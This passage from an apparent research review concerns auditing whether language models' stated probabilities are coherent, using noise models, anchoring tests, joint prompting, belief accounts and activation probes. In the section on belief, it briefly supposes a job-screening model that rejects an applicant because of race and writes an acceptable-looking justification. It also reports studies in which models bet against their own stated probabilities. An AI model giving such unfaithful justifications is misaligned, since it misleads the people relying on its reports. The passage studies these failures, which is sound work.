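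How the variation changed with probability is a little more informative. The original misreading model predicts equal variation at every probability, while the Bayesian Sampler predicts a peak at 0.5. But softmax alone would also produce a peak when a language model reads out token probabilities, and variation tends to shrink near the ends of any scale bounded at 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler, mainly because of a theoretical link between next-word prediction and Bayesian inference, but accept that the answers alone don't show which explanation is correct.

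### Which violations noise can explain

| Violation | Noise that averages to zero | Misreading or hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute complement gap no larger than the noise floor | Yes | Yes |
| Complement reports that still miss one after averaging | No | No |
| Three-way partition that sums to more than one after averaging | No | Yes |
| Three-way partition that sums to less than one after averaging | No | No |
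| "A and B" sometimes rated above $A$ | Yes | Yes |
| Two wordings of one event with different averages | No | No |

The second and last rows assume that every question has the same misreading rate. If "not" made questions harder, negated questions might have a higher rate, $d_n$, than plain ones, $d_e$. The average complement sum would then be

$$1 + (1-2p)(d_e - d_n).$$

If the noise rate is 0.05 for an event and 0.15 for its complement, the two reported probabilities should sum on average to 0.92 when the event's probability is 0.10 and to 1.08 when it is 0.90. Under unequal noise, then, the sum's gap from 1 should change sign at 0.5, which an auditor can check by sorting the pairs by probability. A gap with the same sign throughout needs a different explanation, such as a tendency to say yes. An auditor could still describe that tendency as misreading "no" as "yes" more often than the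 reverse, but this would be a bias, not symmetric noise.

These models probably explain only part of Jev's results. Its complement gap was well above its noise floor, so repeat noise explains little of it. Its reports for the three labels summed to 1.14, which corresponds to a $d$ of 0.14 and predicts an average report of 0.62 for a complement that is true two thirds of the time. Jev's average was 0.624 when the question named the other two labels, almost exactly as predicted, but 0.674 when the question used "not". A pull toward 0.5 could therefore account for the excess in the three-way partition, but not for the extra 0.05 that came with the negation. Unequal noise could explain that extra only if Jev's noise were almost zero on negated questions and large on plain ones, which seems unlikely.

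Neither psychological model fits Qwen3.8-27B's first-token reports if every question has the same misreading rate. Under that assumption, both models predict average sums of at least one for the three labels and for the complements, but the reports' sums were below one in both cases.

Hedging doesn't explain all of Potash's results either. Take a hidden fact with probability $z$, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the probabilities of the event when the fact is true and when it is false. Under the Bayesian Sampler, the average direct report differs from the one that the other average reports imply by

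$$d(1-2d)(2z-1)(x_1-x_2).$$

For any $d$ between 0 and 0.5, the sign depends only on the item, so two models with similar underlying probabilities should err in the same direction, even if one hedges much more. On the HoVer items with verbal evidence, DeepSeek's direct answers were on average 0.19 above the implied ones, and Gemini's were 0.32 below. The samples are small, but if the difference is real, at least one model has an inconsistency that hedging toward 0.5 doesn't explain.

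## How the prompt and surrounding questions change the result

Random variation between repeated answers explains very little of the incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar measured in GPT-OSS-120B. They asked the model each question five times, in fresh sessions and at a temperature of 1, and 95% of the answers were identical all five times, yet the answers were still inconsistent with one another. The amount of incoherence depended heavily on the rest of the prompt, including remarks unrelated to the forecast, and on which other questions were asked in the same session.

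### The stock-return experiment

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. Each prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of one, and left out the company's name. In each session, they asked for the probability of one of the 14 linked events, such as the next day's return falling below −1. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the period began, so its training data can't have included the outcomes.

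The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. For a single pair of complements, these would correspond to gaps of about 0.004 and 0.40. Even the smallest average was about forty times the 0.00005 that rounding could produce. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was also uneven, with a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on only six.

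The fifteen models differed much less in accuracy than in profit. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models had clearly different scores, while 101 had clearly different profits.

Averaging GPT-OSS-120B's five answers before calculating the profit lowered it only modestly, because averaging removes only the variation between answers. The other fourteen models answered each question once, so some of Mistral's 0.1994 could be noise that repeated answers would have revealed, but the experiment can't show how much.

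Some of the stable incoherence may come from miscounting. In the earlier example from this study, the prompt listed 60 returns, and the model reported probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two ranges and 0.8167 for their combination. These are 24, 23 and 49 sixtieths, but 24 and 23 add up to 47. The model seems to have counted the returns separately in each session and miscounted at least once. One example doesn't show how common this is, but a miscount that recurs on every repeat would look just like a stable disagreement between beliefs.

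Questions that link several events increased the measured incoherence. When the prompt showed two stocks, adding 16 questions about both stocks at once raised the average profit by 0.0024. Part of that increase is automatic, because adding events can never lower the profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight events, some containing all the parts of one total and others containing parts scattered across several totals. The average profit was higher for the complete sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

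### Extra information

The same study changed one part of the prompt at a time, using GPT-OSS-120B throughout:

| Added to the prompt | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| The share of the 60 past returns in each range | Lower |
| Instructions to count the returns in each range, start from those shares and then apply judgment | Much higher |
| The company's name and ticker symbol | Slightly higher |
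| The name and a headline from before the market closed | Much higher |

The first two rows concern the same statistics. Supplying the counts helped, but telling the model to work them out hurt. Miscounting would explain both results, although the instruction to apply judgment could also have led the model to adjust differently in different sessions.

A headline is relevant information, so a forecaster may well change all 14 probabilities after reading it, but the new probabilities must be consistent with each other. If good news raises the probability of a positive return by 0.05, it must lower the probability of a return of zero or less by 0.05. A model that applies the news to each question separately will become less coherent as it receives more information.

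In prompts about several days, forecasts for the next day were significantly more coherent when the preamble mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two. An auditor who compares coherence across forecast horizons therefore has to keep such wording fixed.

### Anchors and irrelevant notes

Andrews and Sarkar also inserted one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast. They report that incoherence increased significantly with every note except one about loving gambling. The largest effects were around ten times the baseline.

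Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number that somebody has just seen. To see how it could create a complement gap, suppose a model's report is a weighted average of its usual answer $p$ and a number $a$ in the prompt, with weight $w$ on the number:

$$\text{report} = (1-w)p + wa$$

The same number pulls on the event and on its complement, so the complement gap is

$$w(2a-1).$$

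With a weight of 0.25, an anchor of 70% raises both reports in a pair that would otherwise be 0.40 and 0.60:

| | No anchor | Anchor of 70% | Anchor of 30% | Anchor of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| Complement | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.575 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The gap doesn't depend on $p$. If the usual answers were 0.90 and 0.10, an anchor of 70% would lower the first to 0.85 and raise the second to 0.25, and the sum would again be 1.10. An anchor of 50% has the same effect as misreading or hedging, in that the probabilities of two complements still sum to one, but those of a partition into three or more outcomes sum to more than one.

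This gives the auditor a simple test. If a number in the prompt causes the gap, replacing 70% with 30% should reverse its sign.

Anchoring can't fully explain the stock results, because one of the harmful notes contained no number, only the statement that the requester had drunk coffee that morning.

The two notes with the largest effects are harder to interpret. One said "my gut says the probability is around 70%", and the other said the requester felt optimistic "about this". The wording stayed the same whichever event the question concerned, so a requester guessed 70% for an event in one session and 70% for its complement in another. A model that treats such guesses as weak evidence could reasonably raise both reports, because the two sessions contained conflicting evidence. The note about a phone battery at 70% is a cleaner test because it has no bearing on a stock. To test a gut feeling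 fairly, the auditor should tie it to one fixed event ("my gut says 70% that the return is positive") and use that sentence in both sessions.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models to estimate factual quantities after showing them a high or a low number. The prompt attributed the number either to a random-number generator or to a reliable source, and only the latter made it evidence. Jhang measured the number's effect with an index, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the estimate moved as far as the number did. For random numbers, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 and GPT-OSS-120B about 0.04.

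A note about a phone battery made the model less coherent, but the same model almost completely ignored numbers labeled as random. The tasks differed, since the first concerned probabilities and the second concerned quantities such as lengths or populations. The label may also have helped the model ignore the numbers, because the battery note had no warning that it was irrelevant.

The response format also mattered. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the index fell to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but rose to 0.20 for GPT-OSS-120B.

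Susceptibility to anchors also seems to depend on a model's confidence in its answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models with low confidence followed anchors even when their answers were accurate, while confidently wrong models resisted them. The weight $w$ therefore probably varies by question, so an auditor can't correct for an anchor by subtracting a fixed amount.

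A bare question may have a similar effect without any note. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* reports that models more readily accept claims they know less about. Such a model would give too high a probability to both "the label is X" and "the label is Y" when asked about them in separate sessions.

### Asking the questions together

When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one reply, the little incoherence that remained was about what rounding would produce. Filbry and colleagues found a similar drop on forecasting questions about politics, economics and entertainment. They tested 30 sets of related questions, ten for each of three rules. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, models broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5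 Pro broke the rules in 10% of the sets and Gemma-4-31B in one set out of 30.

One reading is that the model has a coherent view but has to reconstruct it from scratch in each session, and the reconstructions differ. Filbry and colleagues lean toward this reading and attribute the incoherence to the lack of a lasting representation shared between conversations. In the stock experiment, a shared representation could be as simple as the model counting the 60 returns once and using the same counts for every event.

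The other reading is that the model has its own numbers in context and adjusts them to sum to 100%. A person with no idea who will win an election can still write down three numbers that sum to 100%.

*Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) provides some evidence that models adjust their answers to fit earlier ones. Models were given two points on an unknown curve and the type of formula behind it, then asked for the curve's height at other locations, either one per query or all in one reply. When models gave all the heights in one reply, their answers fitted each other better but matched the original points less closely and were less often consistent with the stated type of formula. The models seem to have followed their own earlier numbers and given less weight to the evidence. But the study used GPT-4o and other models of roughly that generation, without step-by-step reasoning, so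 newer models that plan before answering may behave differently.

Asking questions together can also hide how much the prompt affects the answers. A warning that the two points didn't determine a unique curve changed the answers a lot when the questions were asked separately, but much less when they were asked together.

Recent models still answer differently when the questions appear together. Jhang described fictional people and asked for the probability of an unlikely trait B, a fitting trait A, and both at once. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the probability of "both" minus the probability of B, which should never be positive, averaged between 2.3 and 3.4 percentage points higher with separate questions than with joint ones. Jhang notes that joint prompts change two things at once, revealing the logical relation and putting all the numbers in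 one reply. The lower average with joint questions also doesn't show that fewer individual answers broke the rule.

A model's probabilities can sum to one within each reply but differ between replies. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, asked Jev and an open classification model called Laya to sort 2,500 short texts. One question offered broad categories, and another offered all the specific labels. Suppose the first answer gives "banking" 0.70 and "travel" 0.30, while the specific labels in the second add up to 0.45 for banking and 0.55 for travel. Then 0.25 of the probability has moved from banking to travel. By this measure, the average discrepancy across three datasets ranged from 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev and from 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya.

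### How to separate the two readings

Reversing the order of the questions is the cheapest test. Take the bill from the first section, with separate reports of 0.62 for passing and 0.48 for not passing. If the model writes its usual first number and adjusts the second, the order determines the answer:

| | Adjusts the second number | Has one underlying view |
|---|---|---|
| "Passes" first | 0.62, then 0.38 | 0.57, then 0.43 |
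| "Does not pass" first | 0.48, then 0.52 | 0.43, then 0.57 |
| Implied probability of passing | 0.62 or 0.52 | 0.57 both times |

The value 0.57 is only an example, since an underlying view could be any probability. The test depends on whether the two orders agree. A model that reasons before it answers could choose both numbers while reasoning and pass without having held a view beforehand, so the auditor should run the test with reasoning on and off where the service allows.

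In a harder test, the auditor plants 0.30 as the model's earlier report for "passes" and then asks for the probability of "does not pass". A model that only makes the two numbers add up to 1 will report 0.70. A model whose own estimate for "passes" is about 0.57 should answer nearer 0.43 and perhaps flag the earlier number as wrong.

The auditor can also list all 14 events but ask for the probability of only one per session, so that the model has no earlier numbers to adjust. If the answers from the 14 sessions are coherent, listing the related events was enough to make them so. This would support the first reading and suggest that users who need only one number could list the related events in the prompt. If the answers are as incoherent as before, the model probably needs to see its earlier numbers to give coherent ones.

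Another approach is to ask about overlapping groups of events, such as events 1 to 8 in one session and events 5 to 12 in another. If a model has a single underlying view, its two replies should agree on events 5 to 8. If it is adjusting its answers to fit together, each reply should be coherent by itself, but the two may disagree. Joy's results look like a failure of this test for Jev and Laya, although the list of choices and the instruction changed along with the grouping.

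Once outcomes are known, the auditor can also use arithmetic to make the separate answers consistent, then compare their Brier score with that of the joint answers. If the joint answers score no better, the model has added nothing beyond what a simple calculation could provide. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that such simple adjustments can improve one forecast by making another less accurate.

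Andrews and Sarkar's published results don't include any of these comparisons, so both readings remain open for GPT-OSS-120B.

### When phrasing is evidence about the writer

Dragonevskiy argues that a model trained to predict text will give different answers to different phrasings even if training succeeds perfectly. Dragonevskiy imagines a collection of texts by two authors who write equally often. One always says a certain statue is bronze, and the other always says it isn't. The first author writes formally 60% of the time and the second 40%.

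Out of 100 formal texts, 60 are by the first author and say the statue is bronze. A perfect predictor should therefore give "bronze" a probability of 0.60 after a formal question and 0.40 after an informal one.

| | Formal question | Informal question |
|---|---|---|
| The statue is bronze | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The statue is not bronze | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each column is coherent on its own, but an opponent can buy a ticket on "bronze" for 0.40 in the informal context, sell one for 0.60 in the formal context, and keep 0.20 whatever the statue is made of. An auditor who happened to ask about "bronze" formally and its complement informally would get a sum of 1.20, and the reverse would give 0.80.

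In general, let the first author write formally with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and the second with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{first author} \mid \text{formal}) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

The price in the informal context is $(1-\rho)/2$, so the two prices differ by $\rho$, here 0.20. Buying one ticket at the lower price and selling one at the higher price earns that difference. The profit per unit staked across both trades is half as much.

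More data won't close this gap, because the gap lowers the standard training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed. On these statements, a model that answers 0.60 in one context and 0.40 in the other has an average penalty of 0.673, while one that answers 0.50 in both has a penalty of 0.693. Training never compares the answers in the two contexts.

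One objection is that the model is behaving rationally, because style is evidence about the author in this collection and a good predictor should use it. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user chooses a style freely, so it carries no evidence about the statue. The model can't tell from its training that a user's formal and informal questions are meant to be equivalent. The result can therefore be called a defect because training rewards imitation of writers while users want an assistant's assessment, even though the model hasn't broken the rules of probability.

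The reply seems right. Style shows which author is likely to be writing, but not which author is correct about the statue. The 0.60 is a correct probability for how the text will continue, not the probability that the statue is bronze. A gap between the two phrasings then shows that the auditor has measured the wrong thing. The gap is an elicitation artifact and gives little evidence about belief.

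It is less clear how far this applies to real models, because the theorem concerns a perfect predictor of text, and developers train assistants further after that stage. Dragonevskiy's training experiment with a simulated trader fits the theory. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average profit from bets between a Russian and an English question format was 0.116 after ordinary training on facts and 0.137 with an added penalty for errors in the model's probabilities. It fell to 0.041 only when the training also included the simulated trader.

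Disagreement among writers explains other results less well. Qwen2.5-7B's reports were almost perfectly consistent across negations and paraphrases for capital cities, but highly inconsistent for the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers. Writers rarely disagree about which mountain is higher, so gaps in what the model learned seem a likelier explanation.

### When a model sees its own earlier answers

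A model's earlier answers are also part of its context. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a yes or a no as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked another question about the same subject. Switching the inserted answer changed the probability of "yes" to the second question, and the average change ranged from 0.06 to 0.71 across the 22 open models tested.

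An earlier yes didn't shift later answers in a predictable direction. In the most extreme model, Qwen3-0.6B, it made a later yes more likely for every pair of questions. In a version of Qwen3-4B, it did so for 12% of pairs when the model answered as a survey respondent and for 81% when the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant. No standard correction would work for all of these cases. Armstrong inserted the earlier answers, and models might respond differently to answers they generated themselves.

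Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied what happens when a model generates answers to the same question over and over in one conversation. They used multiple-choice questions, which let them read the probability of every option before each answer. Their standard of coherence is the martingale property. It says that the average of the next report, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal the current report:

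$$E[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1,\dots,A_n] = \theta_n$$

where $\theta_n$ is the set of probabilities after $n$ answers, $A_1$ to $A_n$ are those answers, and $k$ is any number of further answers.

Individual reports may still change. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60. If it would report 0.70 after answering yes and 0.45 after answering no, the average is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.60, and the property holds. If it would report 0.80 and 0.60 instead, the average is 0.72, so its reports rise by 0.12 on average although it has learned nothing new.

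On a commonsense question, the average reports of Llama-3.1-8B drifted during about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently generated answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's stable belief, but their accuracy figures give a reason for caution:

| Question set | Asked once, directly | Repeated answers | Repeated answers after five independent ones |
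|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| AI2-ARC | 80.5% | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 78.0% |

Without the independent answers, the settled probabilities identified the right option far less often than a single direct question did. A report can stop changing and still be a poor guide to the answer the model can give. The unusual instruction to keep answering may have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

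There is little evidence on current commercial models. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) compares five turns of one conversation with five independent sessions, so that ordinary variation between repeats doesn't count as drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 0.032 over the conversation and by 0.004 across the independent sessions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The study used only 15 questions per model, so these differences could easily change in a larger sample.

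Longer conversations can also change what a model does. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that discussion and reading shifted models' stated views, and that the models' tool choices shifted to match. An audit that starts every session with an empty context may therefore miss gaps that appear later in a long session.

### Choosing sessions, order and context

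*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes three ways to present questions: one per fresh session (single-item), one after another in the same conversation (sequential), or all in one reply (battery). An audit needs all three, plus the version that lists the related events but asks about only one:

| Presentation | What the auditor compares | What it can reveal |
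|---|---|---|
| Single-item | Reports from separate sessions | The gap that separate users would meet |
| Listed events, one answer | The same reports with and without the list | Whether knowing the related events is enough |
| Sequential | Both orders of each pair | How far one answer moves the next |
| Battery | Shuffled orders and overlapping groups | Whether the model can apply the rules, and whether its replies agree with each other |

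The main figure should come from the single-item sessions. The auditor turns off any memory feature, alternates between questions about events and questions about their complements, uses the same system message and supporting facts for both questions in a pair, and saves the full text of every prompt.

Both questions should also be in the same style and language. The auditor then repeats the pair in a second style and compares across styles. If the probabilities sum to nearly one within each style but not when the pair mixes styles, the phrasing is causing the discrepancy.

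To test the effect of context, the auditor begins with a prompt that contains only the facts needed for the forecast. If a gap appears, the auditor adds the figures the model would otherwise have to calculate, to check whether arithmetic errors caused it. The auditor then adds an irrelevant note without a number, then one containing 70%, then the same note with 30%. A gap that appears only with a note is an artifact of the prompt. But if deployed prompts always contain such material, users will see the gap anyway, so the auditor should report it for both the deployed prompt and the clean one.

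A model may give inconsistent probabilities when asked related questions in separate sessions, but consistent ones when asked them all together. Asking them together gives the model a chance to reconcile its answers; it doesn't correct a fault in the individual questions. If the inconsistency persists across repeated runs and new wordings in separate sessions, it remains a persistent inconsistency for anyone who asks one question at a time.

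## When a remaining gap says something about belief

Suppose a model's reported probabilities stay near 0.62 for the bill passing and 0.48 for it not passing, through repeats, new wordings and a clean prompt. The reports are persistently inconsistent, but whether the model's beliefs are incoherent depends partly on what counts as a belief in a language model. Some researchers hold that a report is only an output, with no belief behind it. Others define a belief as whatever best explains the model's choices, or as an internal state that the reports may not match.

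### Three accounts of belief

One argument for treating reports as mere outputs is that training doesn't require a model to have an opinion about the bill. Developers train the model to continue text and then to write replies that people rate highly, and it can do both without one. On this view, 0.62 and 0.48 are likely continuations of two different prompts. That would also explain why two readouts can err in opposite directions, since there would be no underlying probability for either to measure.

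In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that a system's training goal doesn't determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model may likewise represent which claims are true because this helps it predict text. This argument shows that a model could have beliefs, but not that 0.62 expresses one. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models have any.

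The choice-based account comes from decision theory. Ramsey and later Leonard Savage showed how to work out a person's probabilities from preferences. Somebody who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely. A researcher can also pay people for accurate reports. Under one scheme, a person who announces the probability $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. With a true belief of $p$, the expected payment is

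$$1 - p(1-x)^2 - (1-p)x^2,$$

which is highest at $x=p$, so honesty pays best.

This account doesn't require access to a brain or a model's weights, so it works for closed commercial models. It also concerns what the model will do, which is what users care about most. But a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it, so an odd bet could reflect odd preferences rather than an odd belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside. With people, researchers see a lot of behavior and little of the brain. With an open language model, they can record every activation (the numbers that the model computes at each layer), change it, and rerun the model from the same starting point. Looking inside could also expose a false report. A model that screens job applicants might reject somebody because of race and write an acceptable justification. They propose four criteria for an internal representation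 to count as a belief:

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It mostly matches the truth on settled questions where the model should know the answer | It is no better than chance on capital cities |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys the rules of probability, survives rewording and covers combinations such as "A and B" | It differs between "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" |
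| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects | It works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
| Use | It guides what the model outputs | Changing it leaves the output the same |

All four criteria for belief are matters of degree. Because coherence is one of them, a state that breaks the rules of probability everywhere would be a poor candidate for a belief, even an incoherent one. It therefore makes sense to call a model's beliefs incoherent only if its probabilities mostly fit together and fail in particular places. The philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar point about people.

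### Stated probabilities and clinical decisions

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind their medical decisions. The researchers gave descriptions of patients to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked for the probability of a condition in one session and for a decision (yes, no or defer) in another. Two of the four tasks used real patient data, on heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a pediatrics expert had built for children with fever or persistent crying. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions.

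If a reported probability is the belief that drives the decision, then among patients with the same report, sick and healthy patients should be equally likely to get a yes. In symbols,

$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

where $a$ is the decision, $\theta$ is the true diagnosis, $p$ is the report, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". The model never sees the true diagnosis. If the diagnosis still helps to predict the decision, then the decision drew on something in the patient's description that the report left out. This argument holds whatever the model's preferences are, which gets around the main difficulty with the choice-based account.

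All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, but by different amounts. Adding the true diagnosis cut the error in predicting the decision by 23% for DeepSeek R1 on fever and by 4% for GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease, but didn't reduce it for DeepSeek R1 on diabetes. Some of the link between diagnosis and decision could come from preferences about particular patients, such as extra caution with infants. Controlling for the patient's description usually weakened the link, but it remained statistically significant in 12 of the 16 combinations.

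A failure doesn't show that the model's beliefs are incoherent, because a coherent model with imprecise reports would fail too. Suppose a model says yes whenever its belief is above 0.5, and its beliefs are well calibrated:

| | Sick | Healthy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patients, belief 0.20 | 10 | 40 | No |
| 50 patients, belief 0.60 | 30 | 20 | Yes |

Suppose the model reports 0.40 for all 100 patients but decides yes for 30 of the 40 sick patients and only 20 of the 60 healthy ones. Every decision follows from a coherent belief, and only the report is wrong. Random variation between repeated reports can have the same effect, and in this study its standard deviation averaged about 0.10. The result therefore shows that a single report is an imperfect measure of what drives the decision.

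Passing would also prove little. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model that acted at random and reported random numbers would pass.

Their second test checks whether decisions move in the right direction as the reports rise. The difference in expected utility between two actions is

$$p\,[u(a_1,1)-u(a_2,1)] + (1-p)\,[u(a_1,0)-u(a_2,0)]$$

where $u(a,1)$ is the value of action $a$ if the patient is sick and $u(a,0)$ is its value if the patient is healthy. This is a straight line in $p$. A higher probability of disease should therefore never make "yes" less common relative to "no". Only Llama on diabetes clearly broke this rule. Half of the combinations had significant violations in comparisons that involved deferring, although those comparisons need an extra assumption about how a third option affects the choice between two others. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations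 of either kind. Its reports may be imprecise, but they rank patients in much the same order as its decisions do.

Most models' reports were also fairly stable when the prompt stated a different purpose. When Yamin and colleagues told the models that they would score answers by squared error, the average reports of GPT-5 with high reasoning moved by about 0.07, less than its spread between repeats. Llama's moved by 0.22, more than twice its spread. Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way moved every model's reports more than the scoring rules did.

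Finally, they tested whether the models' reports followed the law of total probability. The models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. The models whose decisions best fitted their reports weren't reliably the most coherent. A model can act faithfully on incoherent probabilities, and an auditor who suspects incoherent beliefs is looking for that combination.

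### Bets against stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found a larger mismatch when models had to bet. They tested seven models that are now a generation or more old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on open questions from Metaculus. After recording each model's probabilities, they showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet so as to maximize either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money. In the logarithmic case, a model with belief $p$ that can buy YES at a lower price $m$ should stake the fraction

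$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

of its capital. With a belief of 0.70 and a price of 0.60, that is a quarter.

In every setting, at most 79% of each model's bets were on the side that its own reports favored, and the GPT models bet against their reports more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly in artificial cases such as a fair coin toss, so a general inability to bet probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

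A model could reasonably treat the market's price as evidence and move its belief toward it, but moving only part of the way can't reverse the bet. If the belief is 0.70 and the price is 0.60, any belief between the two is still above 0.60, so YES is still the better side. A model that accepted the price completely would have no reason to prefer either side. The prompt described the market as fair, so some bets may have been arbitrary. However, the direction of each model's bets was similar under the two goals, with a correlation of around 85% to 90%. Something stable other than the reported probability seems to have determined the bets.

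Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A model that acts on its confidence should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. A score of 1 means that it always does, and −1 means the reverse. For the three open models, they measured confidence in two ways:

| | Frequency of sampled answers | First-token probability |
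|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.573 | 0.761 |
| Mistral Small | 0.684 | 0.421 |

On one set of factual questions, Llama scored 0.636 by frequency and −0.891 by first-token probability. An auditor with only the first-token numbers would conclude that Llama gives up its most confident answers first, while one with only the frequencies would conclude nearly the opposite. So the result of a test against behavior still depends on the readout. Such a test can help an auditor choose between readouts, because there is more reason to treat the one that better predicts what a model does as a measure of its belief. Neither readout predicted behavior better for all three models.

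In a third experiment, models saw part of a patient's measurements, reported a probability of diabetes, and then reported again after seeing the rest. The second report typically differed from the one that Bayes' rule implied from the model's other reports by about 0.24 for Llama and 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second report predicted the diagnosis worse than the first. The experiment used only one-letter answers and their token probabilities, because the models often refused to write a number. It therefore can't separate poor updating from a poor readout.

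### An earlier comparison with text completion

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared open models' answers about chance events with how the same models continued a text describing one, in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* In multiple-choice questions about a single fair die, the larger models almost always chose the right probability. But when a text stopped just before naming the face the die landed on, the models usually favored face 1. Mentioning an earlier, independent roll also distorted the continuation. When the text said a four-sided die had already landed on 1, every model gave at least one face a probability at least 0.12 away from the correct 0.25.

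Mondal and colleagues call the continuation the model's "revealed belief". As with the bronze statue, the continuation reflects what people write, and people don't choose die faces at random. A good predictor of text could favor face 1 while also representing that the die is fair. The continuations handled partial information better than the multiple-choice answers did. When models were told that the result was even, their continuations gave odd faces almost no probability, but their multiple-choice answers were often wrong. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is an early example of why we can't treat next-token behavior as the true belief and check everything else against it.

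### Reading probabilities from activations

A probe is a small, separate model that estimates from a language model's activations whether the language model represents a claim as true. Two early designs show what can go wrong when an auditor uses a probe to explain a complement gap.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on sentences labeled true or false, and it was over 80% accurate on common facts. Herrmann and Levinstein report that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Training the probe on some other negated sentences didn't fix this. Such a probe could by itself create a large gap on a complement pair. The labels also add outside information, as Yamin and colleagues note, so the probe may pick up a distinction that the model doesn't use.

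In 2022, Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels to give consistent answers to a claim and its negation. But if training pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, we learn little about the language model from finding that they do. The probe was also unreliable when the wording of negations changed. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that many properties other than truth are also coherent, such as whether most Westerners believe a claim.

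Forecasts are harder still, because researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on settled facts, and nobody yet knows whether the bill will pass. Using the probe on the bill assumes that the uniformity criterion holds, meaning that the model represents future events in the same way as facts about capital cities.

Suppose that a probe has passed these checks and that the model's reports are 0.62 and 0.48. The comparison could come out in several ways:

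| Probe: passes, does not pass | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|
| 0.57, 0.43 | The model has a coherent internal estimate and distorts it when it answers |
| 0.62, 0.48 | The inconsistency is already present before the model answers |
| 0.80, 0.20 | The probe and the reports measure different things |

Agreement is weak evidence if the probe reads the last layer. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that layer, so the probe may only be detecting the answer the model is about to give. In all three cases, the auditor can learn more by shifting the activations in the direction that the probe associates with "more likely true". If both the report and the model's decisions shift accordingly, the representation guides behavior. If nothing changes, the representation fails the use criterion, even if it is accurate.

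In a related intervention, Pal and colleagues found directions in the activations that separated cases where a model kept its answer from cases where it changed it. Adding these directions made some models defend their confident answers more consistently, mainly on question sets where they had done badly. Researchers can therefore change this behavior by changing the activations, although the directions represented keeping an answer, not a probability.

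### Passed checks that hide a problem

An audit can also make the opposite error and pass a model whose probabilities are useless. Arithmetic alone guarantees that a model passes some checks. For example, the shares of sampled answers to one question always sum to 1.

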